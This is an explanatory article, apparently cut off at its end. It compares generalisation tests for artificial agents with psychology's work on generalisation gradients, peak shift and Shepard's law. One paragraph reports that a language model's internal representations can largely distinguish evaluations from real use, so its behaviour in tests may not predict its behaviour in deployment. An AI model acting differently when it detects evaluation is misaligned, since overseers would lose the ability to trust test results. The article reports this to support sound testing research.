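# Generalisation tests for artificial agents and the analogy with psychology

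## What generalisation is and what an agent test has to predict

Generalisation means responding to a new situation on the basis of what one has learned in another. Psychologists regard it as a central problem of learning, because no person or animal meets exactly the same situation twice, and they have spent about a century measuring how far a learned response carries over. Developers of artificial intelligence face a newer form of the problem. They train an artificial agent, a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them, in one set of situations and then use it in others, where they would like to predict what it will do. Psychologists have long made such predictions about animals and people, so their work is a natural place to look for help, though it is less clear exactly what applies to artificial agents.

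Suppose a bird seizes a black-and-red bumblebee, which stings it in the tongue, and the bird then comes across a bumblebee with black, yellow and white stripes. Chittka and Osorio (2007) use a case like this to argue that an animal would be making a very bad judgment if it treated the second insect as a possible meal merely because the colours had changed. A bird that leaves the second insect alone has generalised, even though it may easily tell the two insects' colours apart. Psychologists distinguish generalisation, which concerns how a learner responds to a difference it may see clearly, from discriminability, which is how easily the learner can tell two stimuli apart.

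Generalisation can also go too far. Some harmless flies look roughly like bumblebees or wasps, and a bird that avoids them misses out on a meal. Chittka and Osorio cite experiments from 1935 in which Mostler offered stinging insects and their mimics to laboratory-reared birds. The birds attacked all of them eagerly at first, but after an encounter with a wasp they also refused fairly crude mimics.

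Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) measured generalisation in a field experiment with wild great tits, reported in *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*. They trained the birds to open small covered dishes, which held a mealworm if the lid carried a printed fly and nothing if it carried a printed wasp. The birds showed no bias on the first day, but by the end of three weeks 88% of the first fifteen dishes they opened at each feeder carried the fly. The experimenters then added printed insects that were new to the birds, blended in steps from fly to wasp, and from the start the birds chose the least wasp-like blends first. The fly and the wasp are the training stimuli, and the blends serve as probes, new situations that show whether the learned response appears. Strictly, a probe should come without feedback. These blends hid mealworms, so only the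 earliest visits measure generalisation, and the sharper discrimination that the birds reached after about ten days reflects further learning.

The agent case is simpler to set up. Dsouza (2022), in *Generalization studies in scientific fields*, placed agents in a simulated hallway where they had to reach a box at the far end and pick it up. Dsouza varied the hue of the box in nine steps from red to green. An agent that has learned to fetch a red box may fetch a green one, wander about or stand still, even though the change in colour makes the task no harder.

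The training does not settle which of these is correct. An agent that ignores the green box has generalised too little if the developer wanted it to fetch boxes of any colour, and one that fetches the green box has generalised too much if the developer wanted only red boxes. In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) call these failures undergeneralisation and overgeneralisation, and judge both against what people expect of the system. A test can establish what the agent does with the green box, but whether that is a fault depends on what the agent is for.

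### How artificial agents learn

The hallway agent learns by trial and error with a numerical reward, a method called reinforcement learning. At each moment a neural network receives the image in front of the agent and produces a probability for each available action, such as turning left or moving forward. This mapping from situations to actions is the agent's policy, written π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. At first the policy is close to random. When a run of actions ends in reward, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, so that similar actions become more probable in similar situations. Over very many attempts, the agent comes to collect a high total reward. "Fetch the red box" is an observer's summary of this behaviour, not an instruction written in the network, and other summaries may fit the training equally well.

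Language-model agents have a longer training history. Developers first train a large neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, then finetune it on more selective material, such as instructions paired with good answers. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes the agent as this model plus a harness, which is ordinary computer code that writes the prompts, carries out the model's requests to use tools such as a web browser, and returns the results to the model.

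The notion of a policy also applies to language models. *Thinking Machines* (2025) describes the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action, with reward shifting the model towards continuations that score better. Finetuning on examples trains the model to imitate sequences of actions that another policy produced. *SENTINEL* (2026) contrasts such imitation with agentic reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own tool calls in a working software environment, observes the results, and receives reward for the whole task or for single steps. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) presents this as a change in how researchers think of the models, from generators of single answers to policies that act over many steps.

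Two things complicate tests of generalisation in such an agent. Its behaviour depends on both the model and the harness, so a new harness can change the situation even when every weight stays the same. It is also hard to tell which situations are new. We can list everything the hallway agent has seen, but a language model's training text is so large that separating generalisation from experience has become difficult (Thalmann and Schulz, 2025), and a probe that looks novel to the tester may closely resemble something in the text.

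In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguish changes between training and use in what an agent observes, such as a new colour of box, from changes in how the environment responds to its actions, such as a slippery floor. For a language-model agent, the change might be an unfamiliar tool or a user with unusual requests. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees about performance on new cases when they come from the same distribution as the training cases, but Ilievski and colleagues note that no guarantees hold in general when the distributions differ. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse (2025) therefore argues that training and testing in the same environment is not enough, and calls for systematic tests of generalisation.

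### From a few probes to many situations

Even systematic tests cover very few of the possible situations. The box in the hallway can vary in size, shape, brightness and position as well as hue, and the hallway's walls and lighting can vary too. Ten such features with ten values each make ten billion combinations. A tester who runs a hundred trials at each of nine hues learns a good deal about nine of these combinations. Any claim about a hue in between, or about a green box in a dim hallway, rests on an assumption that links the tested situations to the untested ones. The assumption may be as modest as "neighbouring hues get similar responses", but the trials alone do not establish it.

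An experiment by Langosco and colleagues and its sequel show that a reasonable assumption about how an agent generalises can easily be wrong. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line placed at random in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The agent therefore seems to generalise by colour rather than by shape. If so, it should also choose the gem over a line of any other colour except yellow.

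Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, checked this in a smaller maze with 100 agents whose training differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting weights and the order of the practice mazes. With the red line, most of the agents again went to the yellow gem. When the line was green, many went to the line and others still went to the gem. This is largely because of how a screen encodes colour. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to detect a yellow line through either channel, and which one it uses is arbitrary. In a version of the maze with plain black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for a little over half of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. Adding the green line was enough to show that "colour over shape" was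 the wrong summary of the agents' behaviour.

The sequel concerns a separate inference, from the tested agent to other agents produced by the same training procedure. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found several whose behaviour was unique. For example, only one strongly favoured a white gem over a yellow line while still navigating well. A tester who examined five agents would have about a 1% chance of including one with any particular one-in-500 behaviour. The maze is a toy environment, and the researchers concede that it may be too uniform for agents to learn anything very general. The problem is worse with the largest models, because nobody can afford to repeat the training hundreds of times and the tester has a sample of one.

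A test may also differ from real use in ways that affect the agent's behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the internal representations of its language model Claude Sonnet 5 appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use. The effects on behaviour have so far been modest, but the finding means that a tester cannot assume an agent will behave in use as it did in a test, however closely the test copies the task.

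### A method, an instrument or a law

Psychology offers a tester in this position at least three things, which discussions of the analogy tend to conflate. The first is a method for choosing probes and measuring responses. The second is a test instrument, which to psychologists means a finished set of items with its scoring. The third is a law, a regularity that the tester assumes to hold before measuring anything. The red-box agent shows that a tester can use any one of these without the others.

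Borrowing the method would mean training the agent on red, holding everything else in the hallway fixed, presenting boxes in graded hues without reward, and counting how often the agent picks each one up. The result is a curve of response against difference from red, which psychologists call a generalisation gradient. The procedure does not depend on whether the curve falls steeply, gently or not at all. Thalmann and Schulz's advice for comparing people with AI systems does not depend on the result either. They ask researchers to define an ability and its measurement clearly, to use tasks from several domains, and to choose tasks unknown to the learner. Researchers can follow both the procedure and this advice even if they believe that people and machines have nothing in common as learners.

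An instrument also fixes the test items, the scoring and the interpretation. A colour test for children, for example, might have twelve coloured boxes in a fixed order, one point for every box that the child fetches after learning to fetch a red one, and a table for interpreting the total. A tester could give the same boxes to the agent and obtain a score within minutes, without choosing probes to suit it or assuming any law. But the score may not mean anything, because the designers will have spaced the colours for human eyes. The agent receives three numbers for each point of the image and may, like the maze agents, depend on only one of them. Two boxes that differ slightly for a child could then differ greatly for the agent, or not at all, and nine points out of twelve would not describe the same tendency in both.

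A tester who borrows a law of generalisation from psychology needs fewer measurements. The best-known candidate is Roger Shepard's universal law of generalisation, under which the response falls off roughly exponentially with distance, provided distance is measured in the right way. The response at distance d, relative to the response to red, is then g(d) = e^(−kd), and a single measurement fixes the constant k. If the agent picks up a slightly orange box 60% as often as the red one, and that box lies one unit of distance away, k is about 0.51, and the formula gives 36% at two units, 22% at three and 13% at four. The tester therefore has predictions for boxes that the agent has never seen, which are needed because probes are scarce.

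The predictions are reliable only if the law holds for these agents, though. Suppose the 60% is an average over ten agents, six of which have learned to pick up whatever stands at the end of the hallway, while the other four respond only to that exact red. The average would then be 60% for both the orange box and the green one, although the formula predicts a far lower rate for green. A developer who relied on the formula would wrongly conclude that the agents would mostly leave green boxes alone. Further measurements with the gradient method would have revealed the error.

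It matters which of the three a tester is using. This raises the questions of which ones carry over from animals and people to artificial agents, and what goes wrong when someone mistakes one for another. That mistake is easy to make without noticing. A researcher may apply the method to a few agents, get a curve like those of pigeons, and treat the likeness as a law from which other findings about animals should follow, as Dsouza hoped might eventually be possible. Or a tester may give an agent a questionnaire written for people and read the score as though it were already established what the score measures in a machine.

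## Generalisation gradients in animals and people

The gradient method grew out of Ivan Pavlov's finding, at the start of the twentieth century, that dogs salivated at other sounds as well as the bell or whistle that had preceded their feeding. The closer a new sound was in pitch to the original, the more they salivated (Shepard, 1987). Researchers took another fifty years to plot this relationship as a dependable curve. A dog that hears a series of new sounds without being fed soon stops salivating, so the experimenter can test only a few. Feeding the dog after each new sound doesn't help, because the dog then learns to associate the new sounds with food.

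In *Discriminability and Stimulus Generalization* (1956), Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish avoided the problem by using B. F. Skinner's technique of rewarding only some of an animal's responses. Much of the later work followed the design of their experiment with pigeons.

### Pigeons and coloured lights

Guttman and Kalish trained four groups of hungry pigeons to peck a small disc on the wall of a box. The disc was lit from behind by light of nearly a single wavelength, which was 530, 550, 580 or 600 nanometres (nm) depending on the group. Wavelength largely determines hue, and people see 530 nm as green, 580 nm as yellow and 600 nm as orange. Pecking the disc produced food on a variable-interval schedule, in which food became available at unpredictable moments, about once a minute on average, and the next peck collected it. A bird on such a schedule pecks steadily, since any peck might produce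 food, and keeps pecking for a long time after the food has stopped.

For the test, the experimenters withheld food and showed each bird its training wavelength mixed in random order with wavelengths on either side. They repeated the series many times, counted the pecks at each light and plotted the totals against wavelength to get the gradient. They randomised the order because birds peck less as an unrewarded test goes on, so a light shown only at the end would draw fewer pecks than if it had come earlier. Researchers often divide each total by the total at the training wavelength, which gives a relative gradient. A bird that pecks 600 times at 550 nm and 300 times at 540 nm then has the same gradient between those points as a bird that pecks 60 times and 30 times.

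The birds generally pecked most at or near their training wavelength and progressively less at lights further away. *When time matters* (Alcalá, Lee and Urcelay, 2026) describes the resulting curve as smooth and bell-shaped, and adds that researchers have found the same pattern across species and kinds of learning. According to the summary of *Experiments in Discrimination* (1958), a Scientific American article on this work for general readers, the rate of pecking fell in proportion to the difference in wavelength, which would give a curve with straight sides and a pointed peak. The difference in shape matters a good deal once an animal has learned about more than one light.

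The details of the schedule seem to matter less. In *Effects of variable-interval value and amount of training on stimulus generalization*, Walker and Branch trained three groups of pigeons on a 501 nm light for ten 50-minute sessions. Food became available every 30 seconds on average for one group, every two minutes for another and every four minutes for the third. The three groups' gradients had similar shapes.

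Psychologists usually measure control by the steepness of the gradient. If pecking falls off sharply as the hue changes, hue controls the pecking. If the curve is flat, the bird pecks regardless of hue, and some other feature, such as the disc itself, must control the pecking. This assumes that the bird can see the differences between the lights.

### Failing to tell stimuli apart

Karl Lashley and Marjorie Wade had challenged that assumption in 1946. Pavlov believed that similar stimuli excite neighbouring places in the brain, and that excitation spreads from one place to the next. The textbook chapter *Attention & Categorization* explains that, on this view, the gradient is an innate feature of the animal's perceptual apparatus. Lashley and Wade argued instead that an animal responds to a new stimulus because it has not registered that the stimulus differs from the old one. The gradient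 would then show only how often the animal confuses the two, and there would be no separate tendency to generalise.

Using four training wavelengths let Guttman and Kalish test this. If gradients reflect confusion, they should be steep where pigeons distinguish hues well and shallow where pigeons distinguish them poorly. The four gradients had similar slopes, even though the data then available suggested that pigeons' discrimination varied considerably over that range. The result was evidence against Lashley and Wade's view, but it depended on the accuracy of the discrimination data. Honig and Urcuioli's review of the next 25 years of research still included a section on the relation between discriminability and slope.

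Lashley and Wade were surely wrong about some cases, such as the bird that avoids a differently striped bumblebee. But confusion could still account for much of the response to probes close to the training stimulus. Researchers cannot tell how much from the gradient alone, so they have to measure perception separately.

*Humans display interindividual differences in the latent mechanisms underlying fear generalization behaviour* (Yu, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2023) uses data from two experiments with 40 people each. The participants saw circles of different sizes on a screen, some of which were followed by a painful electric shock to the wrist. On every trial they estimated the circle's size in millimetres, then rated how strongly they expected a shock, from 1 to 10. The size estimates show how large each circle looked to each person, and the shock ratings show how far the learned expectation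 carried over to other sizes.

In the first experiment, a circle 96.5 mm across preceded a shock on half of its training trials. The probes were three smaller and three larger circles, in steps of about 7.6 mm, and no shock followed them. The second experiment made learning easier. One circle preceded a shock on 83% of its training trials, and another never did. These were the smallest and largest of ten circles, 50.8 mm and 119.4 mm across, and which of them was paired with the shock varied between participants.

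Yu and colleagues then fitted a model to each person's ratings. In its simplest form, the person's expectation v after seeing the training circle starts at zero and changes after each such trial according to

v_new = v + α(r − v),

where r is 1 if a shock came and 0 if it did not, and α is the person's learning rate. Someone with an α of 0.2 has an expectation of 0.2 after one shock and 0.36 after two. The expectation carries over to another circle at distance d as v·e^(−λd), so a small λ means that the person generalises widely. The exponential form is Shepard's law, which the researchers assumed rather than tested.

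The model has four groups of people. Non-learners never connect the circle with the shock, so their ratings don't depend on its size. Overgeneralisers do learn, but their λ is so small that at least 70% of the expectation would remain at a difference of 68.6 mm, the largest in the second experiment. Physical generalisers respond less as the actual difference in size grows. Perceptual generalisers respond less as the difference between the sizes they reported seeing grows, and those reports can change from one showing of the same circle to the next. The researchers placed a person in a group only when the probability of membership under the model was at least 75%.

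| Group | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-learners | 35% | 10% |
| Overgeneralisers | 5% | 7.5% |
| Physical generalisers | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| Perceptual generalisers | 12.5% | 45% |
| Not assigned | 20% | 10% |

The fall in the share of non-learners is reassuring, because the second experiment was designed to be easier to learn from. The rise in perceptual generalisers was unexpected, and Yu and colleagues suggest that it may be due to sampling chance. Each person makes up 2.5% of an experiment's sample, so the shares are rough. Still, very few people in either experiment were overgeneralisers, although researchers have traditionally taken a flat curve as a sign of overgeneralisation.

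In the model, a flat curve can have different causes. If a probe is 20 mm larger than the training circle, someone who has learned well, sees accurately and has a λ of 0.01 will expect a shock 82% as strongly as for the training circle. A second person has a λ of 0.05, which should give 37%, but sees the probe as only 4 mm larger, so the figure is again 82%. A third person also has a λ of 0.05 and sees accurately but has learned almost nothing, with an expectation of 0.1 for the training circle and 0.04 for the probe. On a ten-point scale, ordinary variation in the ratings would hide that difference. All three people would produce a nearly flat line between the two circles, although only the first has a strong tendency to generalise.

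The opposite confusion can also occur. In the second experiment, one participant had a stronger tendency to generalise than another but still had a steeper gradient, because they had learned the connection much better.

Yu and colleagues tested whether their method could separate these causes by simulating 200 people whose type they knew. The model assigned 95.5% of them to the right group. A simpler model that ignored errors of perception counted the perceptual generalisers' mistakes about size as a stronger tendency to generalise. A model that ignored learning overestimated this tendency in most of the simulated people.

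Yu, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2025) reanalysed data from the same 80 people in *The probabilistic and dynamic nature of perception in human generalization behavior* and found large differences in how people perceived the circles. Some gave similar estimates for circles of very different sizes, while others separated them clearly, and most people's perception became more precise during the session. The researchers also point out a circularity in older theories, which inferred how a person represents the stimuli from the generalisation gradient and then used that representation to explain the gradient. Anxious patients tend to generalise fear widely, and the researchers worry that a therapy that tries to change how these patients respond may fail if the problem lies in what they perceive.

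A flat curve would be similarly ambiguous if the hallway agent were tested on boxes of different hues. The agent may have learned to fetch any box, or its network may not distinguish red from green. A further test in which only the red box earns a reward would help to separate these explanations, because an agent that cannot distinguish the hues will never learn to fetch only the red one.

### When the peak moves

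An animal trained with both a rewarded and an unrewarded stimulus may come to prefer one it has never seen. In an experiment published in 1957 and more fully in 1959, Harley Hanson gave pigeons food for pecking at a light of 550 nm but not for pecking at one of 560 nm. Livesey and McLaren (2009) report in *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension* that when Hanson tested the birds on other wavelengths, they strongly preferred 540 nm to 550 nm, the only light they had been fed for pecking. Their pecking dropped sharply at 530 nm and below. This movement of the strongest response away from the unrewarded stimulus is called peak shift.

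The lowest point of the gradient can also move. Stevenson (1966), in *Stimulus generalization*, rewarded pigeons for pecking at a 550 nm light but not a 574 nm light. Birds tested only with lights around 550 nm pecked most at 538 and 544 nm. Birds tested only with lights around 574 nm pecked least at 586 nm, which is further from 550 nm than the unrewarded light was.

Kenneth Spence had published an explanation in 1937, two decades before Hanson's experiment. He proposed that reward builds up a tendency to respond, called excitation, which is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and spreads to similar stimuli. The absence of reward builds up an opposing tendency, called inhibition, around the unrewarded stimulus. The animal's response to any stimulus depends on the excitation at that stimulus minus the inhibition.

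For Hanson's wavelengths, the response at wavelength x is

R(x) = G(x − 550) − w·G(x − 560),

where G is the shape of a single gradient and w is the strength of the inhibition relative to the excitation. Suppose that w is 0.5 and that G is a Gaussian, the bell curve of statistics, with a standard deviation of 10 nm, so that G(d) = e^(−d²/200). The highest response is then at about 547 nm. If G is instead an exponential curve of the same scale, G(d) = e^(−|d|/10), the peak stays at 550 nm.

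| Wavelength | Response with Gaussian curves | Response with exponential curves |
|---|---|---|
| 530 nm | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 540 nm | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 547 nm | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 550 nm | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 560 nm | 0.11 | −0.13 |

The difference comes from the shape of the curve at its peak. A Gaussian is nearly level there, so moving slightly below 550 nm reduces excitation very little. The inhibitory curve is steep at 550 nm, which lies on its flank, so the same move reduces inhibition a good deal and the net response rises. An exponential curve has a sharp peak. Each 1 nm step below 550 nm reduces both excitation and inhibition by about 10%, so the net response also falls by about 10%. With exponential curves of equal scale, the peak stays at 550 nm until the inhibition is strong enough to abolish the response there.

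A few measurements may not be enough to predict behaviour. If a tester trains an animal on 550 nm alone and probes it only at 540 nm, either curve can be scaled to fit both points. But the two curves give different predictions of what the animal will prefer once it has also learned to avoid 560 nm. The tester who fixed the constant k with a single orange box had the same problem, because they assumed a pointed curve without checking the region near the top.

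Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed experiments on insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including people. They concluded that rounded, Gaussian curves describe gradients better than exponential ones on dimensions such as wavelength, where the total amount of stimulation stays the same. This does not settle whether Shepard's law is true, because the law concerns distance as the learner perceives it, not distance in nanometres.

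Spence's account also predicts that the peak shifts further when the unrewarded stimulus is closer to the rewarded one. In the Gaussian example, moving the unrewarded light from 560 to 570 nm reduces the shift from 3 nm to about 1 nm. Weinberg (1973) found this kind of relation in rats that earned rewards while they heard 14 clicks a second but not while they heard clicks at another rate. The closer the unrewarded rate was to 14, the further the peak moved.

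The simple subtraction does not fit all of Hanson's results. In the worked example, the response at 540 nm is still weaker than at 550 nm, whereas Hanson's birds clearly preferred 540 nm. With curves of this width, w would have to exceed about 0.84 to reverse the order. The height of the curve is a more serious problem. Subtraction can only lower it, but Hanson's birds pecked more at their shifted peak than birds trained on 550 nm alone pecked at theirs.

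Later theories keep the overlapping gradients but change the account of how the animal learns. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* (Lee and Livesey, 2018) describes one family of models, in which each light activates many small elements along the dimension. Elements that respond strongly to both training lights gain little associative strength, because the unrewarded trials offset the rewarded ones. Elements that respond mainly to the rewarded light gain the most, and many of them lie on the side away from the unrewarded light. According to Livesey and McLaren, models that combine such generalisation with learning from prediction errors can fit animals' gradients very accurately.

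### Following a rule

Peak shift can make an animal appear to have learned a relation. The bird in the Gaussian example should favour 547 nm over 550 nm, so an observer might conclude that it has learned to choose the shorter wavelength. But it should also favour 540 nm over 530 nm, which breaks that rule. Peak shift and relational learning predict the same choices near the training stimuli but different choices further away, so a tester needs distant probes to distinguish them.

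People often do follow the rule. Someone who has learned to put a large circle in one category and a slightly smaller one in another may think "the larger one goes on the left". This rule is easiest to apply to an enormous circle, although such a circle looks like neither original. Accuracy then keeps rising towards the ends of the range, and the gradient has no peak near the training stimulus. Livesey and McLaren list experiments with this outcome for brightness, weight, pitch, position and the angle of lines.

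They designed their own experiments to make the rule hard to find. In the first, 32 people learned to press one key for a slightly yellowish green and another for a slightly bluish green. Unrelated patterns appeared between the colours to prevent direct comparison, and by the end of training people were right only about 67% of the time. They then classified 15 hues from greenish yellow to greenish blue without feedback. At first, accuracy was highest for hues a little beyond the training colours, as in peak shift. As testing went on, accuracy became highest at the extremes.

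The second experiment linked this change to what people could put into words. According to Lee and Livesey's summary, people who had noticed the difference between the two greens during training followed the rule from the start of the test, while the others began with a peak shift and moved to the rule later. The others seem to have learned from the test itself, even without feedback, because its wider range of hues made the relevant difference obvious. A test without feedback can therefore alter the responses it is meant to measure, so testers should look at how responses change during the test as well as at the average.

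Lee and Livesey asked whether people who already have a rule can fall back on similarity. They used patterns of nine coloured circles, which were bluer and larger in one category and greener and smaller in the other. They told each participant to attend to either colour or size. In the test, one group could apply a rule about that feature on every trial. For the other group, the feature was midway between the categories on half of the trials, so the rule could not be applied. On trials where the rule could be applied, the first group produced the steadily rising gradient of a rule, while the second produced a peak shift. The shape of the second group's gradient also depended on whether the rule had been applicable on the previous trial.

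The same person can therefore produce two quite different gradients after one course of training. Lee and Livesey conclude that people learn the physical features of the stimuli as well as the rule, and that the test conditions affect which of the two shows in their behaviour. A rising gradient could also mean that the person generalises so broadly by similarity that the peak lies beyond the last probe. Lee and Livesey therefore asked participants how typical each pattern was of its category. Someone who generalises this broadly should find the extreme patterns typical, while someone who follows a rule can classify them confidently and still find them odd.

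Experimenters can also choose training that makes a simple rule useless. Alcalá and colleagues asked people to predict lightning from coloured rectangles. An aqua rectangle usually preceded lightning, while a slightly greener one and a slightly bluer one never did. Neither "the greener, the more likely" nor "the bluer, the more likely" works in this task, so people have to judge by similarity to the aqua. In an experiment with 252 participants, some saw the lightning as soon as the rectangle disappeared and others only after an eight-second gap. The gap produced a broader gradient, and a second experiment with 250 participants, who pressed a button instead of giving ratings, gave the same result. The width of a gradient therefore depends partly on the training, so it isn't a fixed trait of the learner.

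### From short to long and from long to short

*Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat* (Kosaki and Pearce, 2015) showed that rats generalise between lengths more strongly in one direction than in the other. Most theories assume that generalisation is equally strong in both directions, so that if an animal trained on A responds half as strongly to B, an animal trained on B should respond half as strongly to A.

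The experimenters trained rats to escape from a square pool of cloudy water by finding a platform just below the surface. Two opposite walls each had a black panel with a platform in front of it, and the other two walls were bare. In the first experiment, 12 rats learned with panels 50 cm long and 12 with panels 100 cm long. Both groups learned equally fast. The experimenters then removed the platforms, put a 50 cm panel on one wall and a 100 cm panel on the opposite wall, and measured how long the rats searched near each.

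Rats from the 100 cm group spent almost equal time near the familiar panel (30.7%) and the shorter one (28.1%). Rats from the 50 cm group spent significantly more time near the unfamiliar 100 cm panel than near the 50 cm panel. A second experiment with panels of 25 and 50 cm gave the same pattern. In a third, with panels of 25 and 100 cm, rats trained with the long panel clearly preferred it to the short one, while rats trained with the short panel showed no reliable preference.

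Kosaki and Pearce consider three explanations. The first is that a longer panel is a more intense stimulus and so provokes a stronger response. But rats should then have searched more keenly in front of long panels during training too, and there was no sign that they did. The second is that a long panel contains everything a short one does and more, so a rat moving from short to long loses nothing familiar. This explains why the response need not weaken, but not why it became stronger when the panel doubled in length.

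Kosaki and Pearce prefer an explanation that goes back to Spence. A bare wall is in effect a panel of zero length, and the rats never found a platform there. If inhibition builds up around zero, it will spread more to short panels than to long ones, and the peak response will shift towards longer panels. This would also explain the third experiment, since a panel four times as long as the original may lie beyond the shifted peak. However, they had no independent evidence that bare walls inhibited the rats, and they say that none of the explanations covers all their findings.

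The effect also occurs in other animals and with other stimuli. Rabbits that have learned to blink at a quiet tone blink more strongly at louder ones, while those trained on a loud tone respond less to quieter ones. Kosaki and Pearce also cite a report of the same asymmetry in 67 experiments from Pavlov's laboratory, with lights, whistles and bells. Ghirlanda and Enquist found that gradients often keep rising when stimuli vary in intensity. Some artificial agents that learn to balance a pole also generalise asymmetrically, though not necessarily for the same reasons as rats.

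This means that a tester who trains on one stimulus and probes with another cannot infer what would happen if the two were swapped. It also challenges any theory that predicts generalisation from distance alone, because the distance between a short panel and a long one is the same in both directions.

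## Psychological distance and Shepard's universal law

A 50 cm panel and a 100 cm panel differ by 50 cm whichever one a rat learns about first, but centimetres may not measure the difference the rat perceives. The same doubt applies to every gradient plotted against a physical unit, because the choice of unit affects the shape of the curve. Suppose a listener has learned to respond to a tone of 1,000 hertz (Hz) and responds half as often for every octave (a doubling of frequency) between that tone and a new one. The listener then responds half as often to 500 Hz and 2,000 Hz, and a quarter as often to 250 Hz and 4,000 Hz. This gradient is exponential and symmetrical when plotted in octaves, but in hertz it is a straight line below 1,000 Hz and a long, flattening tail above it. A researcher who plotted it in hertz might look for separate laws for lower and higher tones, although one law describes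 both.

Shepard (2001), in *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*, points out that red and violet, at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, look more similar to each other than either does to green. Generalisation is also greater between rectangles that differ by 90 degrees in orientation than between rectangles that differ by slightly less. A gradient over wavelength or angle would therefore fall and then rise again, and changing the unit or stretching the axis cannot prevent this.

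A difference of 10 nm may also be obvious to one species and invisible to another. A curve plotted in physical units therefore mixes two relationships, one between the physical stimulus and what the learner perceives, and one between the perceived difference and the response. In *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, Shepard and Kannappan separate the two and look for a general law only in the second.

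Perceived difference still has to be measured. Gustav Fechner argued in the nineteenth century that sensation grows with the logarithm of physical intensity, and S. S. Stevens later argued for a power law. According to Chater and Vitányi, in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, psychologists have worked on the question for a century and a half without apparent resolution. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, avoided this question by inferring psychological distances from the learner's behaviour.

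### Inferring distance from behaviour

The method starts from a table of response probabilities. Each stimulus in a set serves as a training stimulus with its own response, and p_ij is the probability that the response learned to stimulus i appears when the learner meets stimulus j. These probabilities are a poor measure of similarity as they stand, because they also depend on how well the learner knows each response and on whether it favours one of them. Shepard therefore combined four of them into a single number:

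g_ij = √(p_ij p_ji / (p_ii p_jj))

Suppose a learner gives the correct response to stimulus 1 on 80% of trials (p_11 = 0.8) and to stimulus 2 on 70% (p_22 = 0.7). The response learned to stimulus 1 appears on 20% of trials with stimulus 2 (p_12 = 0.2), and the response learned to stimulus 2 appears on 10% of trials with stimulus 1 (p_21 = 0.1). The top of the fraction is 0.02 and the bottom is 0.56, and taking the square root gives a g of about 0.19. The value of g between any stimulus and itself is 1.

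The division removes some kinds of bias. If the learner gives the first response more often to every stimulus, both p_12 and p_11 increase, and a common factor cancels. The formula also gives the same result when stimuli 1 and 2 are swapped. It replaces the unequal rates of 20% and 10% with one value, so an asymmetry like that of the rats and their panels disappears.

Multidimensional scaling then turns the g values into a map. The non-metric form, which Shepard and Joseph Kruskal developed in the early 1960s, uses only the rank order of the values. A computer ranks all pairs of stimuli from most to least generalisation and places one point in a space for each stimulus. It compares the order of the distances with the ranking, moves the points to reduce the disagreements, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement. The remaining disagreement is the map's stress, and by a common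 rule of thumb a stress above 0.2 means a poor fit. Extra dimensions make a good fit easier, so researchers look for the smallest number that fits acceptably. The resulting map is the learner's psychological space, and plotting g against distance on it gives a gradient that does not depend on physical units such as nanometres or hertz.

Shepard applied the procedure to Guttman and Kalish's pigeon data and to people's judgments of how similar 14 spectral colours are. He reports that an exponential curve with one adjustable constant fitted both gradients closely. The 14 colours also fell almost on a circle, much like Isaac Newton's colour circle, although the procedure does not require one. Red and violet lie near each other on that circle, so the gradient no longer turns upwards. The pigeons' lights covered too narrow a range to show whether their map is also circular. Shepard obtained similar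 curves for speech sounds, sizes of circles, geometric shapes and Morse code signals.

### What the law claims

Shepard claims that, to a good approximation, the probability of generalisation falls exponentially with distance in psychological space. He adds that this distance follows one of two metrics (rules for combining differences), depending on how the dimensions of the stimuli are related.

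Some dimensions are separable, meaning a learner can attend to one and ignore the other, as people can with the size of a circle and the tilt of a line through it. The distance between two stimuli is then the sum of their differences on each dimension, which psychologists call the city-block metric. Other dimensions are integral, meaning they blend into one impression, like the brightness and saturation of a colour. Differences of x and y on two integral dimensions combine as the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance √(x² + y²).

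The metric affects what a tester should expect when two features change at once. Suppose changing either feature alone halves the response. If the features are separable, the law predicts that changing both will reduce the response to 25%. If they are integral, the combined distance is only 1.41 times that of a single change, so the predicted response is about 38%.

The law describes generalisation after training with a single stimulus, so it does not directly describe Hanson's pigeons, which had also learned about an unrewarded light. Shepard and Kannappan expect the curve to change shape as the learner finds out which other stimuli have the same consequence. The law also does not determine how steep the curve should be, so a learner that responds to almost everything and one that responds to almost nothing new can both obey it, with different values of k.

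Some researchers also defend a weaker version, in which the gradient need only be convex, falling steeply at first and then flattening. Several papers call this shape "concave" or "concave upward". An exponential curve is convex, but so are many others, and the formula that gave predictions for the hallway agent depends on the exponential version.

Using that formula also requires knowing the distances between the boxes. To obtain them by Shepard's method, a tester with nine hues would have to train the agent separately on each hue and test it on all nine each time, measuring 81 response rates to build the map. The law therefore saves measurements only when the tester already has a suitable map.

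### A test with photographs

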